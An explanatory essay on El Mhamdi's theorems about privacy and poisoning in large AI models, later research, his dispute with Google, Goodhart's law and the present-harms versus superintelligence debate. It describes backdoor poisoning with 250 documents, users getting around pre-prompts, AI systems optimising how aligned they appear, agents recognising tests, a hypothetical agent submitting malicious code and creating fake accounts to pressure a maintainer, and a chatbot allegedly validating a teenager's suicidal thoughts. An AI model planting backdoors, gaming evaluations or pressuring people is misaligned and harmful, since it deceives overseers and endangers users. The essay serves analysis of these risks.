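Companies had practical remedies, which El Mhamdi and his co-authors called "alchemical fixes" because they sometimes work but nobody can explain when they will fail. One was fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more reliable dataset. They agreed that it seems to reduce harm, but said it provides little guarantee. They cited an experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Asked who QAnon was, GPT-3 gave a factual answer about the American conspiracy theory. When the same question followed others typical of conspiracy forums, it described QAnon as a government insider exposing the "Deep State".

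Pre-prompting means telling the model how to behave through written instructions placed before the user's message. El Mhamdi and his co-authors called this poor engineering, since users had got around such instructions with very simple requests. They also warned that a long conversation could push the instructions out of the text a model can take into account, a problem that has eased as models have become able to handle more text. Their main objection, which applies to both remedies and to testing, is that nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and a model that behaves well on those may behave badly on the rest.

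### What later work found about privacy

Google has since trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters and an ε of at most 2 (Sinha and McKenna, *VaultGemma*, 2025). In the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised its training data. They gave it 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every non-private Gemma model in the comparison.

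Privacy greatly reduced the model's performance. It got 11 per cent on a trivia benchmark, compared with 40 per cent for a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6 per cent for GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. Sinha and McKenna judged it comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier.

VaultGemma doesn't refute the privacy theorem, because its guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, while the theorem is about protecting people. If someone's address appears in fifty sequences, the model may learn it. Sinha and McKenna acknowledged this, and wrote that protecting whole users would be better where data clearly belong to particular people. Repeated documents also weaken the guarantee, because it covers each copy separately and Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. By the simplest calculation, seven copies of one sequence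 raise ε from 2 to 14, and e^ε from about 7 to over a million. El Mhamdi and his co-authors had made the same objection to earlier private models.

The model is also small enough to meet the paper's condition for accuracy, if sequences take the place of users. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences, or thirteen for every parameter. Sinha and McKenna found that private training works best with a much smaller model than a company would otherwise choose, which is consistent with the theorem. A private language model can therefore be somewhat useful, but privacy still greatly reduces its accuracy. Both the 2022 paper and the *VaultGemma* report state that private fine-tuning does not protect the data used in the original training.

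### What later work found about poisoning

The evidence on poisoning is more favourable to El Mhamdi and his co-authors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

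This is worse than the poisoning theorem suggests. The unavoidable error in the theorem shrinks with the poisoners' share, and at 0.00016 per cent it would be about two millionths of the radius. Yet the attack worked, and its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. An informal argument in the 2022 paper fits the finding better. If a model has more parameters than data points, honest data leave some directions untouched, and a few poisoned examples can control those. A rare trigger is similar because honest documents don't contain it, so they don't teach the model any other response.

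For the same reason, the experiment reveals little about propaganda, the danger the authors stressed most. Someone who wants to change a model's answers about vaccines has to compete with a huge amount of honest text, and 250 documents may be far too few.

Souly and colleagues also found that more training on clean data weakened another kind of backdoor, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a product. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors can survive this training and that the attack succeeded more often in larger models. This supports the authors' doubts about fine-tuning.

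El Mhamdi's own group has used poisoning for protection. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models of up to 1.4 billion parameters learn secret responses that appear nowhere in their training data. Poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens was enough, and the models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on unpoisoned data. The owner of a dataset could use the method to detect that someone had trained a model on it without permission. El Mhamdi was one of four advisers on the doctorate that lead author Wassim Bouaziz completed in December 2025.

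### The dispute with Google

An April 2023 New York Times story, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, describes El Mhamdi's break with Google. He worked there part-time when, in January 2022, the company refused to let him publish a paper that used theorems to warn that the biggest models were more vulnerable to attack and posed unusual privacy risks. Google's reviewers wanted substantial changes, but he declined and released the paper through École Polytechnique instead. He resigned in 2023, giving "research censorship" as one of his reasons. He said the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" the benefits and called its release "premature deployment".

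The story doesn't give the paper's title, but the description matches. According to a footnote in both public versions, Google's approval system had long stalled the paper because one author was also affiliated with the company.

Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said in the story that the company continued to make responsible AI "a top priority" and used its AI principles and internal governance to share advances responsibly. He didn't address El Mhamdi's paper. The Times also reported that a later executive presentation included a warning about similar privacy violations, so at least some people at Google shared part of his concern. Because neither the story nor the footnote specifies the changes Google wanted, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers objected to the mathematics, the tone or the conclusions.

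### Two versions and their demands

The 2022 and 2023 versions have the same two theorems and the same example of one poisoner per thousand users. Rouault joined as an author for the second. "Large AI models" replaced "foundation models" throughout, and "safety" replaced "security" in the title. The revision also discusses ChatGPT and its first competitors, and adds the criticism of pre-prompting. Some of its language is milder. It calls differential privacy "not sufficient", where the 2022 version called it "flawed". Despite the new title, the theorems still cover the same dangers, privacy and poisoning, and neither concerns a machine that escapes human control.

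Between 2022 and 2023, the authors' demands changed more than their mathematics. In 2022 they asked for drastic regulation, pre-deployment audits like those for drugs and vaccines, and a moratorium on the large-scale development, deployment and commercialisation of these models. In 2023 they removed development from the moratorium but added a demand for a presumption of non-compliance. Regulators would assume that a large AI model breaks the law, for instance the European Union's data protection regulation, until its developer proves otherwise. Developers would also need a certificate before selling a model, issued through a process involving powerful, well-funded and independent agencies.

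The moratorium would apply to any high-dimensional model trained mostly on heterogeneous data from users, and so would cover recommendation algorithms as well as chatbots. It targets products already in use, unlike the pause proposed in a March 2023 open letter, which concerned the development of more powerful systems.

The theorems support these demands less than the word "impossible" suggests. They rule out a guarantee of near-perfect accuracy against every possible attack, but aviation regulators require only good evidence that crashes are very rare. If certification required the guarantee that the theorems rule out, no large model could pass and the moratorium would become a permanent ban. If it required only that successful attacks be rare and their effects small, developers would have to prove this by experiment, and the theorems wouldn't decide the outcome. The authors didn't specify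 which standard they meant. Their better argument for moving the burden of proof is that civil society often lacks the money, time, expertise and data to prove a violation.

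## 2023 to 2026: disagreement and common ground with research on superintelligence

El Mhamdi does not seem to have published a view on longtermism or human extinction. In 2019 he remarked that one can argue for the urgency of safety without invoking "far-fetched" machines, which is the closest he has come to comparing present and future AI, though he may have said more in lectures. In their 2023 paper on large models, he and his colleagues mention neither superintelligence nor extinction, and they do not rank present harms above future ones. Calling him an opponent of research on superintelligence would be an exaggeration.

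His papers do contain most of a case for working on present systems first:

1. Systems already in use affect billions of people.
2. Researchers can observe the harm those systems do.
3. Companies benefit when people worry about distant risks instead of current products.
4. Teaching a machine what people value, from unreliable data, is the same problem whether the machine is weak or strong.

El Mhamdi and his co-authors explicitly state the claim about billions of people. They describe observed harms but don't contrast them with speculative ones. They only hint at the claim about companies, and they come close to stating the one about a shared problem. The conclusion that present systems should come first is inferred from what they write.

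### Scale, evidence and company interests

These systems clearly reach many people. Besides recommenders, El-Mhamdi and colleagues discussed phone keyboards, which can learn from a message before the messaging app encrypts it, and Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, which reportedly had 660 million users in China. But the number of people exposed doesn't show how badly they are hurt. It also can't settle whether present-day harms should rank above superintelligence, which would presumably affect everyone.

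The claim about observation is only half right. Researchers can observe failures in existing systems, which they can't do with a machine nobody has built, but El Mhamdi and his co-authors argued that testing misses most of them. In one of the paper's examples, YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones, so an auditor who tried only the obvious search would have concluded that YouTube was reliable. In another, TikTok removed content tagged #StoptheSteal, a slogan of people who denied Donald Trump's 2020 defeat, but missed #StoptheStealing. Auditors also can't try every search in advance, because 15 per cent of each day's Google searches have never been made before.

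Finding a bad search result is also easier than proving that it hurt someone. Vendrov and Nixon, who wanted more people to work on recommenders, added a note to their post in 2021 conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was weak and speculative. Researchers can observe present systems and check whether a fix works, which is a good reason to expect faster progress on them but not evidence that they are the greater danger.

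El Mhamdi and his co-authors discussed company interests only through analogies. They noted that the sugar industry had promoted research on fat to draw attention away from sugar, and compared Google's instruction that its researchers "strike a positive tone" with campaigns by tobacco and oil companies. They didn't accuse anyone of using superintelligence as a distraction, but Laurence Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne University, did in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025).

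Some company leaders gain from grand predictions. Fortune (2024) reported Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and advised readers to remember his financial interests. But the article was about the head of Mistral, a French competitor of OpenAI, who called the industry's fascination with human-level AI "very religious" while asking for light regulation. Dismissing distant risks can evidently be good for business too. A company's motive for repeating a claim doesn't make the claim false, especially when people with nothing to sell also believe it.

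El Mhamdi's own experience supports the narrower claim that outsiders have a reason to study companies' current products, whatever they think about superintelligence. According to a footnote in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), Google stalled the paper while one of its authors worked there because the paper named YouTube as an example of misalignment. Some of the main reviewers would have accepted the same paragraph about other companies' platforms. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, Google was protecting a current product from criticism.

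### When a measure stops working

The stalled paper is also the best support for the claim that weak and strong systems share a problem. In it, El-Mhamdi and Hoang study Goodhart's law, which they had already invoked in their 2019 book. They wanted to know when a measure stops being useful as a target and how bad the results can get.

They gave each option, such as a video or a version of an algorithm, a true value G and a measured value M. The difference between them is an error ξ, so

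M = G + ξ

Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M. If M and G are uncorrelated among the remaining options, selecting more strictly is useless, which the authors called the weak law. If the correlation is negative, selecting more strictly does harm, which they called the strong law.

The outcome depends largely on how often very large errors occur. Under a bell curve, they are rare enough to ignore. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are uncommon but still occur, as very high incomes do in a population. Suppose half of a platform's videos are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. The platform promotes every video that scores above a threshold. To pass a threshold of 5, a good video needs an error above 4 and a bad one needs an error above 5. The table compares a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1 and a heavy-tailed error that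 is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5).

| Threshold | Share of good videos, bell-curve error | Share of good videos, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 85% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 64% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 56% |

A stricter threshold always helps when the errors follow a bell curve, but when they are heavy-tailed it helps only up to 2 and then does harm. Nearly every video that passes a high threshold then has an enormous error, so one point of real quality makes little difference. The bad videos that pass even score higher on average than the good ones (18.3 against 17.7 at a threshold of 11), because they need a larger error to pass, and the larger a heavy-tailed error has to be, the more it tends to overshoot.

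In this example the share of good videos falls back towards 50 per cent but never below it. Over-optimising loses the benefit of measuring, but the platform does no worse than if it had picked videos at random. It can do worse only if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has the heaviest tails for the worst options, and proved that the average true value then falls without limit as selection gets stricter. A recommender would be in this position if the most harmful videos were also the ones that occasionally attract a huge audience.

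They also derived a rule of thumb by which, if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than the top 48 per cent (the paper prints 49) can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the assumptions that true value has an upper limit and that the error is heavy-tailed. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang let both have heavy tails, the harm in their example began only around the top one in four million. If the true value has the heavier tail, the measure works very well under strict selection. The risk therefore depends on which tail is heavier, and they didn't measure either one on a real platform.

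They suspected that recommenders, by changing their users, produce heavy-tailed errors. To illustrate, they simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm shows, and a company that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the company's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on true satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

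The authors warned that this wasn't compelling evidence about practice, and the scoring formula gives another reason for caution. A recommendation that matches the user's taste exactly earns 100,000 points, while one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so the formula itself helps to produce extreme results.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error and true value are independent. When both follow bell curves and the true value varies more than the error, the measure gradually stops distinguishing between the top options, but those options keep getting better. They called this case benign. For example, if the true value has a variance of 1 and an independent error has a variance of 0.25, options that score above 10 have an average true value of about 8.

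Their other case is much worse. The true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and large errors occur mostly when it is close to 0. If the chance of an error above x is x^(−2), options that score above 100 have an average true value of about one ten-thousandth. With a lighter tail of x^(−3), that average is about one millionth. So the link between error and true value can matter more than how heavy the tail is. Majka and El-Mhamdi also redefined the strong law to mean that the true value falls to its minimum. By that definition, the video example meets only the weak version of the law.

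### How much the two fields share

El-Mhamdi and Hoang wrote that the strong law may apply to "essentially any algorithm" deployed in a complex environment that it modifies. That would include a superintelligence, though they didn't mention one. Researchers who worry about superintelligence had already used the same idea. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) applies Goodhart's law to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It builds on Yudkowsky's argument that optimising a measure also tends to maximise its divergence from the goal.

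El Mhamdi and researchers on superintelligence draw on each other's work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cited work on whether optimal agents seek power, and Majka and El-Mhamdi cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors when they called theoretical guarantees key to mitigating "the global risk of AI". This common ground is mathematical and doesn't commit El Mhamdi to any view of how likely a catastrophe is.

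The common ground has a limit, though. In the Goodhart papers, someone uses a measure to select among options that have no awareness of it. An advanced AI might be aware of the measure, and the 2018 paper warns that an AGI could end up optimising how aligned it appears to humans. El Mhamdi's research on Byzantine participants does allow for deliberate lying, but its methods work by comparing a liar with an honest majority. If a company has one very capable model and it is deceptive, there may be no such majority.

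Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommender systems are an excellent place to test robustness, because intelligence agencies and marketers attack them constantly. They also warned that success with recommenders could create false confidence if the methods stop working above some level of capability. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the AGI alignment problem, but could imagine the figure being as low as 0.1 per cent or as high as 90.

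### Whether extinction outweighs everything else

Preventing extinction may be worth far more than reducing present harms, even if those harms are real. Vendrov and Nixon tried to compare the two in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. People were collectively spending about 100 million years per year on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. If better recommendations made that time 1 per cent more worthwhile, the gain would be 1 million QALYs a year. For AGI, they used a figure of 3 billion QALYs a year from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism.

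By their figures, the spillover from recommender work to AGI alignment would be worth between 300,000 and 3 million QALYs a year, about as much as the direct benefit. But doubling the effort on AGI alignment itself, which they assumed would reduce the risk by 1 per cent, would be worth 30 million, at least seven times the two benefits of recommender work combined.

The 1 million figure leaves out political violence and bad medical decisions, the harms that Hoang and El Mhamdi stressed most. Including them might not close the gap, because at 50 lost years per death, recommenders would have to cause more than half a million avoidable deaths a year, and nobody has shown that they cause anywhere near that many. But the result depends heavily on the 3 billion figure, which nobody can check. If the true figure were a hundredth as large, recommender work would rank higher. Vendrov himself had "very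 low confidence" that the numbers meant anything.

In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, calls superintelligence hypothetical and objects to treating it as inevitable. It also criticises effective altruism for a narrow, quantitative view of reason. The point about inevitability is fair but doesn't answer the argument for taking superintelligence seriously, which assumes only a modest probability that it will be built. Hoang and El Mhamdi reasoned this way in 2019 about a 1 per cent chance of human-level AI. The criticism of quantitative reasoning is stronger here, because a guess at the probability, which nobody can test, determines the conclusion.

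Vendrov and Nixon thought the most serious objection was that recommenders are less neglected than AGI alignment. They argued that companies would eventually align recommenders anyway, once someone proved that it was practical and profitable. Yet they estimated that probably fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on the problem full-time, and their figure for AGI alignment, about $10 million a year, dated from 2017. The objection has weakened since then, because AI companies have built their own alignment teams and an extra researcher in AGI alignment probably matters less than before.

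### Ethics, safety and two open letters

The public argument has been more about who defines the problem than about numbers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories worried about propaganda as well as loss of control. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential 2021 paper calling language models "stochastic parrots", replied that the letter distracted from harms companies were already causing, and blamed longtermism for the distraction.

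An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, similarly argues that the inherent risks of complex models have nothing to do with outsmarting humans. It says software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody can vouch for it. This resembles the complaint by El-Mhamdi and colleagues about "alchemical fixes", and they too used the phrase "stochastic parrots". But they didn't add that other risks are imaginary, and their argument doesn't depend on that claim, because if nobody can vouch for a chatbot, the same is true of a more capable successor.

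In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Like the moratorium that El Mhamdi and his co-authors proposed in 2023, the ban would make developers wait for evidence of safety. However, a company could obey the ban and still run a harmful recommender. The 2023 moratorium no longer covered development, so a company could train ever more capable models as long as it didn't deploy them at scale, which someone who fears losing control of a model inside a laboratory would find inadequate.

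### Agents and lawsuits

The 2023 moratorium covered only large-scale deployment and commercialisation. It would not have prevented an AI agent, during a laboratory test, from submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

Such a case would be hard to assign to one side of the dispute. Researchers on superintelligence have long warned about AI systems acting against people's wishes, but here the system would already exist and its target would be a real person's project. El Mhamdi has studied fake accounts and tampering with shared resources since his doctorate, though he mostly had human attackers in mind. One could treat the model as a Byzantine participant without deciding whether it had intentions.

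Agents may also learn to tell when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the test is less informative about how the model behaves otherwise. This weakens one of the main reasons to start with present systems, which was that they are easy to observe.

Lawsuits over chatbots support the case for putting present systems first. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. The allegations concern an identifiable person and a product already in use, and they don't depend on predictions about future AI.

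They also fall outside El Mhamdi's theorems on privacy and poisoning, since a chatbot can encourage a delusion without leaking anyone's data or being trained on malicious data. Goodhart's law may be more relevant if OpenAI trained ChatGPT to please its users, but the family would have to prove that with evidence about ChatGPT itself. Under the presumption of non-compliance that he and his co-authors wanted, OpenAI would have had to prove its product lawful before selling it.
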